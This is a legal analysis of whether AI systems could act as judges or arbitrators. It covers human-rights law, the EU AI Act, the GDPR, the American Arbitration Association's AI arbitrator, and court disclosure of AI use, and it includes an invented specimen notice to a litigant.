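The child's inability to consent and the permanence of some mistakes would remain good reasons for a human decision even if opinion changed. But if machines clearly made better decisions about children, it would be hard to justify insisting on a human who did worse, whatever the law then required. It is difficult to see how anyone could show this, though. Researchers could have a machine decide old cases and compare its answers with the judges', but that would show only whether they agreed. To find out whose decisions were better for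 children, a court would have to let the machine decide some real cases and then wait years to see how those children fared.

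## Whether the law allows a machine to act as a court

A machine would need legal authority to decide cases, even if it decided them better than human judges. In Europe the main obstacle is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees everyone a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 6 does not expressly require the tribunal to be human, and the European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on whether software could qualify. Vos thinks it probably could not. EU law allows AI to assist judges, subject to duties that do not yet apply. A court would almost certainly need new legislation before it could hand contested cases to a machine.

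### The wording of Article 6

The Convention binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, where the Human Rights Act 1998 gives it effect in domestic law. Article 6 covers criminal charges and disputes over "civil rights and obligations", such as debts, injury claims and arguments about where a child should live, with no exemption for small sums.

The word "tribunal" gives some support to each side. In *Belilos v Switzerland* (1988), the Strasbourg court described a tribunal by its function, as a body that decides matters within its competence on the basis of rules of law, after following a set procedure. Software could arguably do that. But in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the court said that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. A test might show that a program is competent,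 but moral integrity is a quality of people. The Icelandic case concerned a minister who had broken the rules when she chose judges for a new appeal court, so nobody had reason to argue about machines, and the judgment does not settle whether one could be a tribunal.

The European Court of Human Rights judges a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether they appear independent. A program cannot be pressured through its pay or career, but the people who control it can change its decisions, sometimes by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. If the justice ministry ran the system, the government would control the judge in cases where it was the defendant. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, warns about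 influence from governments and private suppliers and recommends that judges decide which AI tools courts adopt.

Control is already a problem with much simpler software. Satterthwaite describes a Polish system that assigns cases to judges at random. In a single draw it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice to examine the system, partly because its source code is not public. The system only assigns cases, and a language model that decided them would be much harder for outsiders to check.

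Impartiality means that a judge has no personal bias and that a reasonable observer would have no good reason to suspect any. A machine has no financial stake in a case and no family ties to the witnesses, but the language models that Patel and colleagues tested tended to favour companies and government more than people did. A human judge's general outlook does not usually disqualify her, so a slight leaning in a model might not either. However, a party with good reason to distrust a human judge can ask for a different one. If every court used the same model, this would be possible only if the state kept some human judges available.

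The requirement that a tribunal be "established by law" is probably the easiest to meet, because a parliament can pass a law. The requirement stops governments from setting up courts by executive order, and the Icelandic case shows that it also covers how judges are chosen. A statute that only let a minister approve "a suitable system" might therefore fail, since the minister could replace the decision-maker at will. Parliament would need to specify how courts select and test a model, and who may change it.

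### Vos's argument and the case against it

Vos made his fullest argument on Article 6 at Durham University in May 2025. He said that machines are a product of their training, so they can imitate independence but never have it. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but thought that people already allow for this when they call a human judge independent. He saw the crucial difference as a machine's inability to feel empathy or show mercy.

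The point about training is not very convincing as he put it. Judicial independence means freedom from improper influence, and no judge is free from every influence. A judge who learned contract law from an opinionated professor is still independent, because the professor cannot tell her how to decide a case. A much better reason to doubt a model's independence is that its owner can retrain it at any time. Courts could reduce that problem by keeping control of the model themselves.

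Mercy has a place in criminal sentencing but very little in a dispute over a €900 repair bill, where a judge cannot excuse the owner from paying because she is short of money. A losing party also cannot overturn a judgment merely by showing that the judge was cold. Vos may well be right that people value the human qualities of judges, but this is a better argument for changing the law to require a human judge than for thinking that Article 6 already does.

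The best argument that a machine could act as a court rests on the purpose of Article 6, which is to protect people from judges who are biased, controlled by the government or too slow. A well-tested machine under judges' control might do this better than an overworked human, and Article 6 promises a hearing "within a reasonable time". The Strasbourg court also interprets the Convention as a "living instrument", in the light of present-day conditions, so its drafters' assumption in 1950 that a judge would be human need not be decisive.

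A defender of human judges could reply that the court has mainly used this approach to extend people's rights, and that it may be much less willing to use it to remove a protection everyone took for granted when the Convention was written. This reply seems slightly stronger, especially if the state forces a machine on someone who wants a human judge, but a court could reasonably go either way.

Vos has said that he can see both sides. In October 2025, he gave his impression of opinion on whether a machine could meet the Article 6 test: "Some think so, but many more think not". A Polish article, *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), argues that Article 6 implicitly requires a human judge and should do so explicitly. Vos has also suggested considering an amendment to the Convention. All 46 states would have to agree to change Article 6 itself, but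 an optional protocol could bind only the states that chose to join it.

Vos also said that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, a court might breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs its decision, and that Article 6 might then need softening. That reading seems too strict. A judge who consults a textbook does not make it a member of the court, and the same should be true of software as long as the judge actually decides the case.

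Article 6 would not necessarily stop Parliament from authorising machine judgments. If an Act clearly authorised them, British courts could not strike it down. They could declare it incompatible with the Convention, but it would remain in force. A losing party could then take the case to the European Court of Human Rights.

### Courts as the last resort

Vos's other main argument is that court decisions differ from the many automated decisions people already live with. Software helps to decide people's pensions, benefits and utility charges. People can challenge those decisions in court, but a court's own decision is, in Vos's words, "the end of the road".

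Suppose a program wrongly stops a man's disability benefit because it has confused him with another claimant. A human judge who hears his challenge can notice the mistake. If a second program hears it instead and relies on the same faulty record, he may lose again without ever having explained the mistake to a person. The risk is greatest if both programs use the same model, because they are then likely to make the same errors.

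As Vos recognised, this is an argument for having a human judge at the end of the process, but not necessarily at the start. But the first ruling on a small claim is often final in practice. Whether a later human hearing would satisfy Article 6 depends largely on how fully the judge could reconsider the case.

### The International Covenant and the UN report

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty that applies far beyond Europe. Its Article 14 guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law" in both criminal and civil cases. Vos noted in Sydney that the Covenant binds Australia but is not directly applicable in its national law, so an Australian litigant could not rely on Article 14 alone to demand a human judge.

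The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, calls the right to such a tribunal absolute. So if a machine does not count as a tribunal, a state could not justify using a machine by pointing to a long backlog or the small sums involved. But this does not help decide whether a machine counts as a tribunal.

Satterthwaite interprets the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal as including access to a human judge. Her office carries weight, but her reports do not bind states, and she gives little legal argument for this reading. She reports that the judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some said that family cases need sensitivity, or that only a human verdict respects a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision.

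The claim that AI cannot reason is hard to assess without a definition of reasoning, since models can already apply some legal rules more reliably than judges. Satterthwaite argues more persuasively that some people depend heavily on the outcome of a claim that looks small, and that they should not have to give up a human decision.

Satterthwaite speaks of "access" to a human judge, which a German debtor has when objecting to an automatic payment order. Her report also mentions, without condemning them, states that use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision in high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. It is less clear whether she would accept a machine's decision in a disputed case if the parties could then appeal to a human judge. Her remarks on small claims suggest that she would want a human judge from the start.

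The Council of Europe has also drawn up a treaty on AI, which 16 countries had signed by the time of Satterthwaite's report. It requires them to take measures to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine judicial independence or access to justice. This is too general to settle the argument, because supporters of machine judges also say they want to improve access to justice.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to courts in the EU's member states but not in the United Kingdom. It prohibits a short list of uses, which does not include machine judges. Annex III classes AI for judges as "high-risk", so courts may use it if they and their suppliers meet certain duties. Point 8(a) of the annex covers software meant to help judges establish the facts, find and interpret the law, or apply it to a case. It also covers similar systems for mediation, arbitration and other alternatives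 to court, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

The Act's clearest statement against machine judges is in its introduction. According to the European Union's *Recital 61* (2024), AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not itself impose a duty. Point 8(a) mentions only systems that "assist" a judicial authority, but Vos thought it would be surprising if the definition did not also cover systems that make the decision themselves.

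A court would probably conclude that the Act assumes a human judge. But a government that wanted to test machine judgments could argue that lawmakers would have included them in the list of prohibited uses if they had meant to ban them.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight does not have to mean deciding each case. An engineer who monitors the error rate and can switch the system off oversees it in a sense without reading any judgments. The article *Judges-in-the-loop* considers a stricter arrangement, in which the judges who use a system review each output and decide whether to follow it. If Article 14 requires only the engineer's kind of oversight, it does little to keep judges in charge, and their control depends mostly on recital 61.

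The table below gives examples of how the European Commission classifies court software, taken from its *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the AI system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims, or payment orders for undisputed debts | High-risk |
| Finds relevant precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
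| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it has not addressed | Exempt |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Assigns cases to judges by specialism and workload | Outside point 8(a) |

Most of these classifications are sensible, but a chronology can influence a decision more than its place in the table suggests. In the dispute over the Cologne garage's bill, a chronology that left out the phone call would make the owner's case look much stronger. Satterthwaite makes a similar point about summaries, which can lead a judge to disregard whatever they omit. Choosing which events to include involves some judgment about what matters, although the Commission reasons that a system that compiles a chronology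 only organises the evidence and draws no conclusions from it.

The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so Germany's existing system for payment orders is probably outside it, even though that system issues orders with no human involved. A language model that drafted the same orders for a judge to sign would be high-risk. This result is odd but makes some sense, because fixed rules are easier to check than a language model.

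None of the duties for high-risk court systems applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A court that introduced a drafting system in October 2027 and left its design alone could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties applied.

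### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If a machine alone ordered the car owner in Cologne to pay the garage, that would have legal effects for her. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a dispute between two companies would normally fall outside Article 22.

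Under the exceptions to Article 22, an organisation may make a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The last exception is the most important for courts, because a parliament could use it to authorise machine judgments. In practice, a state must therefore legislate under Article 22 before it lets a machine decide a person's case.

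The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as medical records. A fully automated decision may rely on it only if the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Vos's favourite example, damages for personal injury, depends almost entirely on medical evidence. Such claims may therefore be harder to automate lawfully in the EU than claims for unpaid invoices, even if the calculation is just as simple.

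A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a human is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit scores that a German company, SCHUFA, calculates for lenders and other businesses. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business using it relies on it heavily. By analogy, a court might breach Article 22 if its judges signed almost everything the software recommended. The analogy is uncertain because judges, unlike banks, have a legal duty to decide each case independently.

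The GDPR applies to courts, but ordinary data protection regulators cannot supervise them when they are acting judicially. This protects judges from outside interference. A litigant who objected to a machine's ruling would therefore probably have to persuade another court.

### National rules and the need for legislation

Most of the national debate is about when judges may use AI, and rules on that do not necessarily settle whether a machine could decide a case by itself. In England and Wales, the judiciary's October 2026 policy lets judges use approved tools but bars AI from determining the outcome. In 2019, France outlawed the use of analytics to predict how individual judges will decide, a narrower prohibition that Satterthwaite says was the first of its kind. It protects judges from profiling, but does not stop software from helping them or address whether software could replace them.

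In some countries the constitution expressly forbids judges to delegate their authority. Elsewhere, a machine may be unable to decide cases because no law gives it the power. Vos says that replacing human judges in England and Wales would "incontrovertibly require legislation", whether or not Article 6 allows it, so the judiciary could not introduce machine judgments by relaxing its own policy alone. In Australia, even legislation might not be enough for the most serious federal crimes. Section 80 of the constitution requires a jury when they are tried on indictment and, as Vos observed, it is hard to imagine a machine as a jury.

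In a March 2025 ruling on judges' use of AI, the Supreme Court of Pakistan linked the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". This explains well why a losing party might resent a machine's decision, but it is a weaker objection to machines where a human judge now reads the papers in a few minutes and never meets either party.

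Many courts have had no specific rules on AI. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, cited by Satterthwaite, up to 44% of judges and other people working in justice systems had used AI for work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines. Many jurisdictions have since published guidelines, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Such guidelines can cover how a judge uses a chatbot, but they cannot give software the legal authority to act as a court.

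China has gone further than most countries in using AI in its courts, but it offers no clear example of a machine judge either. Vos says that its criminal sentencing system keeps a human involved. Satterthwaite is more worried about the pressure on that human, because AI tools there monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform to the software's output. A judge who expects trouble for disagreeing with the software is not very independent, even if the law says that the decision is hers. A rule that only forbids replacing judges with machines would not solve this problem unless courts also protected judges who depart from the software's recommendations.

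Germany's payment orders and the British scheme for automatic online convictions show that legislatures are willing to let software produce binding results. Both apply only when the claim or charge is undisputed. No country appears to have authorised a machine to give judgment in a contested case without a human judge. In August 2026, Vos still described this as a future development, though one he thought inevitable "in some fields in some places".

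## Commercial disputes where the parties agree to a machine decision

Two companies can already agree to settle a dispute through arbitration instead of in court. They choose a private decision-maker, or ask an institution to choose one, and promise to obey the decision, called an award. Courts generally enforce an award much as they enforce a judgment. Since companies can give up a judge in this way, they could probably choose a machine to decide instead, although few seem to have done so. The American Arbitration Association has come closest to offering this, with an AI system that drafts the award for a human arbitrator to review and sign.

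### Why agreement changes the legal position

A court has power over a defendant whether or not she accepts it, so the state owes her a proper tribunal. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement. Section 1 of the Arbitration Act 1996, which governs arbitration in England and Wales, leaves parties free to decide how to resolve their disputes, subject only to safeguards that the public interest requires.

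Vos argued in *AI in Arbitration* (2026) that choosing a machine to decide a dispute is like choosing which country's law applies to a contract, and he was not unduly worried by the idea. Two months later, in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), he saw no objection in principle if those choosing were "competent commercial parties".

The comparison with choice of law slightly understates the uncertainty of agreeing to a machine decision. A company that chooses English law can ask a lawyer what that law says, but it cannot easily find out how a model will treat its evidence. Still, companies often accept human arbitrators they know little about, so uncertainty alone is a weak reason to stop them from choosing a machine.

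It is less clear that a machine's decision would count as an award. Section 26 of the 1996 Act provides that an arbitrator's authority "is personal and ceases on his death", which suggests that Parliament had people in mind. If an English court took that view, the parties could still promise by ordinary contract to pay whatever sum the program produced, as some contracts let an accountant fix a price. But the winner would then have to sue on the contract instead of using the faster procedure for enforcing awards.

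### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator became available on 3 November 2025, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. The association had trained it on its own past construction awards (more than 1,500, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*) and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

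Suppose a tiler says a builder owes her $30,000, and the builder replies that some of the tiles cracked. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, in force since 18 February 2026, the case would go as follows.

1. The tiler files a short description of the dispute and the amount she wants, and pays $2,500, which also covers the human arbitrator's fee. She gets it back only if the builder refuses to use the system.
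2. The builder has 10 business days to agree and respond. If it wants to counterclaim for repairs, it pays another $2,500. If it refuses the AI process but the contract calls for arbitration by the association, the case moves to an ordinary arbitration.
3. The tiler sends her arguments, evidence and legal authorities within 10 business days. The builder has 10 more to answer, and she has another 10 to reply.
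4. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and both sides can comment on the summaries.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and must normally issue the final award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, choosing from the association's list. The parties can object to that arbitrator for bias, lack of diligence or another legal reason.

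The American Arbitration Association's current web page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes a stage in which the AI lists the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, then analyses each one and takes the arbitrator's comments before drafting the award. The parties see neither this analysis nor the draft. If the AI misreads a date and concludes that a tiler finished late, she may learn of the mistake only from the final award. The arbitrator can then correct clerical and calculation errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

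The association insists that a human always decides the outcome, but in its rules it asks the parties to consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on how thoroughly the arbitrator works.

The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list some faults in the software that would alarm a litigant. One page could wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no statement of her position, and the analysis of key issues sometimes failed to appear. An update that month also fixed a fault that had let the system work towards an award from an unfinished analysis. The parties might notice that a statement was wrongly marked as missing, but they cannot see the analysis, so they have no way to notice problems in it.

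Sources differ on the maximum claim value. Vos was unsure in August whether it was $25,000 or $50,000, and Mondaq's article mentions only "low value" cases. The association's rules contain no limit. The fee sets a practical minimum, since few people would pay $2,500 to recover $3,000.

The association has since opened the system to other commercial disputes, though only for claims about money, and it does not offer binding AI-led arbitration in California. It advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions 20–25% faster. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), an information sheet from the month before the launch, gave similar figures and attributed them to early testing, so they are not based on many real disputes. The modest time saving makes sense because steps 2 and 3 alone can take 40 business days, or eight weeks, however quickly the AI writes.

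Few parties seem to have used the system at first. It had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A lawyer writing for Mondaq had predicted this kind of difficulty. In more than twenty years of practice, he could not recall a dispute in which both sides wanted to arbitrate, let alone before a machine. Once a dispute has started, one side often benefits from delay, and it can block a process that needs both signatures by refusing to sign.

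### Challenging an award

Vos thought the bigger question was "what will happen when it goes wrong, as it surely will". In an arbitration based in England and Wales, a party's main recourse is section 68 of the 1996 Act, which lets it ask a court to set aside an award for a serious irregularity that has caused, or will cause, substantial injustice. Vos pointed to one irregularity on the statutory list, an award obtained in a way that is contrary to public policy. A party who has lost before a machine may find others more useful, such as a failure to deal with all the issues or to follow the agreed procedure.

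A wrong answer is not in itself an irregularity. The tiler would have grounds for a challenge if a machine overlooked her claim for extra materials altogether, but probably not if it considered the claim and misread an invoice. English law also allows appeals on points of law, but the parties can exclude them, and many arbitration rules do.

If the parties agreed to a machine's draft followed by human review, and the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, the loser could argue that this was not the procedure they had agreed to. That argument is good in law but hard to prove. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, parties agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness, and because they never see the draft, they cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed anything.

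If the loser's assets are in another country, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention of 1958, under which most countries enforce each other's arbitration awards. Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse enforcement that would be contrary to its country's public policy. Courts usually interpret this exception narrowly, but they could disagree about whether it covers awards made by machines. A machine's award made in London might be valid in England but unenforceable against a company whose assets are in a country that insists on human arbitrators. The parties' consent would not necessarily help, because they cannot waive another state's public policy.

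Lawyers expect challengers to argue that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), New York lawyer Omer Er wants institutions to disclose how far the AI was involved and what data trained it, so that the parties' consent is informed and explicit. Without that, he thinks a public policy challenge could plausibly succeed.

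The argument that an arbitrator improperly delegated the decision to AI is stronger when the parties never agreed to its use. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve asked a federal court in California in 2025 to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on AI to write it. In essence, he complained that the person who was supposed to decide his case had not done so. A party who has agreed to a preliminary decision by AI can hardly make that complaint.

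### eBay's 60 million disputes

Vos said, without giving a source, that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, each within 24 hours and 90% of them without human intervention.

The numbers probably come from Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution for eBay and its payment company PayPal until 2011 and has given much the same figures for the system of that period. If so, they are well over a decade old and may include PayPal's disputes. They also do not show that software decided 90% of the cases. Much of the system's work was helping buyers and sellers settle, for example by asking what had gone wrong and suggesting a refund or replacement. In those cases the buyer and seller resolved the dispute themselves, without an eBay employee.

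eBay is not acting as a court even when it imposes a result. If a buyer says a £120 camera never arrived and the seller has no proof of delivery, eBay can refund the buyer under its own guarantee and recover the money from the seller. It does not have to decide who would win under contract law, and the seller can still sue the buyer for the price. A court judgment would normally prevent either party from suing again over the same claim, and the winner could use the state's powers to collect the money.

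eBay also has commercial reasons to keep buyers happy, which would disqualify a judge. Many sellers may put up with its decisions because £120 is not worth a fight or because they cannot afford to lose their account. The system is good evidence that people will tolerate quick, standardised decisions about small purchases, but much weaker evidence that they regard those decisions as just.

### When consent is free and informed

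Companies are in the best position to consent to a machine decision after a dispute has arisen. By then they know how much is at stake and whether the case depends on documents or on somebody's memory, and either can refuse and keep ordinary arbitration. Even then, one side may know much more about the AI than the other. A large builder with hundreds of disputes will learn which arguments the AI tends to accept, while a tiler may use it only once.

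A newer product could widen that gap. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to give one party a simulated decision. A builder could run its side of the case privately, reword its arguments until the result improved, and agree to AI arbitration only if it expected to win. The simulation would be an imperfect guide because it would not include the tiler's real submissions. Still, consent would be fairer if both parties had access to the simulator, or if each had to disclose using it on the dispute.

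A contract clause agreed before any dispute avoids the veto, but the parties know less about what they are accepting. The American Arbitration Association applies whichever version of its rules is in force when the case is filed. If companies name its AI arbitrator in a contract today, a different model could decide their dispute under different rules in 2029. They could reduce this risk by requiring fresh consent after any major change.

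The wording of the rules and the design of the online form can also affect whether a party really consents. The first version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) allowed the timetable to start once the deadline for a response had passed, without expressly requiring at that point that the respondent had agreed. Another rule required both parties' consent, so this may only have been loose drafting, and the February 2026 version made agreement a condition of starting the timetable. Until the July update, the online form also selected a binding award by default, although the parties could choose an advisory one. A party who completed the form quickly could have accepted a final decision without really choosing it.

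Consumers usually have far less choice. A person who opens a phone account accepts pages of standard terms, and American courts generally enforce an arbitration clause among them. The clause may refer to rules that an institution can change. Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration rules* (2025) reports that the association now decides consumer cases worth $25,000 or less on documents alone unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary. Previously either party could insist on one. A consumer can therefore lose the right to insist on a hearing without making any new decision. These rules are not about AI, but documents-only cases are the easiest for an AI to take over.

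English law is stricter and treats a standard term as automatically unfair if it makes a consumer arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less. Such a term does not bind the consumer, so a company could not use one to impose a machine arbitrator in most everyday disputes. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because refusing would have meant giving up professional competition. The arbitration therefore had to provide the safeguards of Article 6.

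Before accepting a machine decision, a party should at least know what the machine will decide, what a human will check, how often that version of the system has been wrong in similar cases, and how they can challenge the decision afterwards. Each party should agree separately after the dispute arises, and neither should have to pay extra for refusing. The American Arbitration Association's process meets several of these conditions, but the association does not appear to have published error rates.

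If a court offered a machine's decision today or a judge's in eighteen months, it would formally meet the conditions, but a small firm waiting for £9,000 could hardly refuse the machine if it might go bankrupt before the hearing. Its customer might refuse the machine in order to pay later. If the court required both to agree, the people whom delay hurts most would often be unable to use the machine. If the court required only the firm's consent, it would be imposing the machine on the customer. Penalising unreasonable refusals would let the machine decide more cases, but the customer's consent would then be less free.

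Supporters could argue that offering a machine decision harms nobody and shortens the queue for everyone else, but this is true only if the government keeps the same number of judges. It might cut them as demand fell, until the wait was eighteen months again and few people could realistically choose a judge. Parliament could guard against that by setting a maximum wait for a judge before courts offered the choice. Courts could also compare what people choose at different waiting times. If most accepted a machine when the wait was eighteen months but few did when it was three months, they would mainly be trying to escape the queue.

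## Telling the parties what a machine decided

A party who does not know that a machine will decide her case cannot opt out or check the file it was given. If she finds out only after losing, she may have missed the chance to correct the file. A one-line statement that a machine made the decision would meet the condition Vos set in 2023, but it would not help the losing party find a mistake.

So far, the question of disclosure has arisen mainly when judges have used AI to help them, and courts have answered it differently. An English tax judge voluntarily disclosed using AI. Colombia's Constitutional Court has imposed a detailed duty to disclose, while the highest court of the Argentine province of Chubut has held that judges need not list the tools they use.

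### What a court could disclose

| What the court discloses | What a party can do with it |
|---|---|
| That it used a machine | Refuse the machine, if the law allows, or read the decision more critically |
| Which step the machine carried out | Check that step, for example by comparing a summary with the original documents |
| The system and its version | Look up test results and known faults |
| The material and instructions the machine received | Spot a missing document or a slanted instruction |
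| How the machine reached the outcome | Find the point that decided the case and contest it |
| How to object, by when and at what cost | Act before the deadline |

The step at which a court used AI usually matters more than the fact that it used AI, because the software could have done anything from correcting the judge's spelling to picking the winner. If every judgment carried the same general sentence about AI use, people would soon stop reading that sentence.

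The software's version can also matter. If a party to an American Arbitration Association case knows only that "AI" helped with her award, she cannot tell whether the software still had the faults that the July 2026 update fixed.

Most of this information is more useful to the parties before the decision than after it. If the court's scanner missed the second page of a letter, a party who sees the list of documents beforehand can send the page again, but one who first sees the list in the judgment may need to appeal. An explanation of the outcome has to come afterwards, so a court would need to give notice twice.

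The deadlines should also allow for the time people need. Vos pointed out in Sydney that AI can reach a conclusion in seconds, while people may need days or months to understand and accept it. A court could issue a decision an hour after the last document arrived, but the losing party would still need time to get advice.

### A specimen notice

Suppose the car owner in Cologne had objected to the garage's €900 claim, and the law let a machine decide the dispute if both sides agreed. Before the decision, the court could send her this notice. The program and test results are invented.

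> A computer program can decide the garage's claim against you for €900. If it does, no judge will read the papers before the decision takes effect. The program is CourtModel, version 3.1. In May we tested this version on 400 old repair disputes, and it reached a different result from the judge in 31. The program will read only the garage's invoice, the garage's letter of 12 June and your letter of 10 June, and it will not speak to anyone. We enclose the instructions we have given it. If a document is missing, please send it by 15 July. You can have a judge instead, at no extra cost and without giving a reason. The wait for a judge is about five months. If we do not hear from you by 15 July, a judge will decide the claim.

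If both sides accepted, the decision would come with a second notice:

> The program decided that the owner owes €500. The garage says she agreed to extra work by phone, but it has no record of the call. When we ran the case again with a record of the call added, the program awarded €900. Either side can appeal to a judge until 20 August. We have kept everything the program read and wrote, and will send you a free copy.

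The owner gets a judge if she ignores the first letter, whereas a debtor who ignores a German payment order normally loses. Defaulting to a judge protects people who never open their post, but it would also keep many cases away from the machine. A court under pressure to save money might want to reverse the default and treat silence as consent.

The program and the judges disagreed in almost 8% of the old cases, but this is not necessarily the program's error rate, because the judges may have been wrong in some of those cases. The court should still publish the figure, because the owner has no other way to assess the risk.

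### Two judges who disclosed their use of AI

Judge Christopher McNall's August 2025 ruling in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC*, in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. The case covered eleven tax appeals worth about £15 million, and the taxpayers wanted documents from HMRC, the UK tax authority. McNall granted part of their request and ordered HMRC to search its files again.

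The judge ended his decision with eight paragraphs on AI. He had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat on the judiciary's private platform, "principally" to summarise the documents, and had checked that the summaries were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. He considered the case suitable for AI use because it raised a single procedural issue, which he could decide on paper without judging anyone's honesty. He wrote, "This decision has my name at the end", and took responsibility for all of it.

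This is a good disclosure for a machine-assisted decision. The parties learned which tool McNall used and for which step, and the ruling lists the submissions he considered. They did not get the summaries or his instructions to Copilot, so they could not check whether a summary had left out one of their points. The word "principally" also leaves open whether he used Copilot for anything else. The parties had agreed to a decision without a hearing, but the ruling does not record that anyone asked them about AI beforehand.

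In January 2023, a Colombian judge consulted ChatGPT in a case about whether a health insurer had to waive charges and pay for transport for a child with autism. In the judgment, he set out his legal reasoning and his answer, said that he was consulting ChatGPT, and copied in his questions and its replies.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a child's case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024). It found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, mainly because he had decided the case before using it, and that the child's family had received due process. But it found that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. The country's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), explains in its summary that copying out the questions and answers is not enough to meet them. Some of the information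 from ChatGPT was also not entirely accurate.

The Court used the order of the steps in the judgment to infer when the judge had decided. This is rather weak evidence, since a judge can consult a chatbot before writing a judgment and describe the consultation at the end of it. A record of when he sent each question would have been more reliable.

### When the parties found out by accident

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed over the evidence, without mentioning AI. While reading the judgment, the appeal judges found a sentence that plainly came from a chatbot: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

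Point IV rejected the defence's objections to the two main pieces of prosecution evidence: security camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The judge had not disclosed any use of AI. The appeal judges did not know which chatbot he had used, so the common description of this as a ChatGPT case goes beyond the evidence.

The appeal court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial, although neither side had raised the point. Judge Carina Estefanía wrote in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025) that nobody could trace the trial judge's reasoning without knowing what he had asked the chatbot to do. She added that the court would never have discovered his use of AI without the stray sentence.

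Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026 in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that a court can annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Judges deliberate in secret, so they do not have to list what they used. Appeal judges can review only the published reasons. The province's rules on AI still bind judges, but breaking them does not automatically invalidate a judgment.

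The case went back to a different panel of the appeal court to decide the defence's original complaints, as Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) also reports. That seems a sensible remedy, because those judges can consider the objections to the footage and the expert report, which may make a second trial unnecessary.

The ruling is less convincing as a rule about disclosure, because a defendant has to show that the AI harmed him, but the judge can keep secret the information he would need to show it. Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar*, an opinion piece that contrasts the two rulings, raises the question of what should happen if AI does influence a judge's reasoning. The highest court's approach answers this only if the influence leaves a defect in the published reasons.

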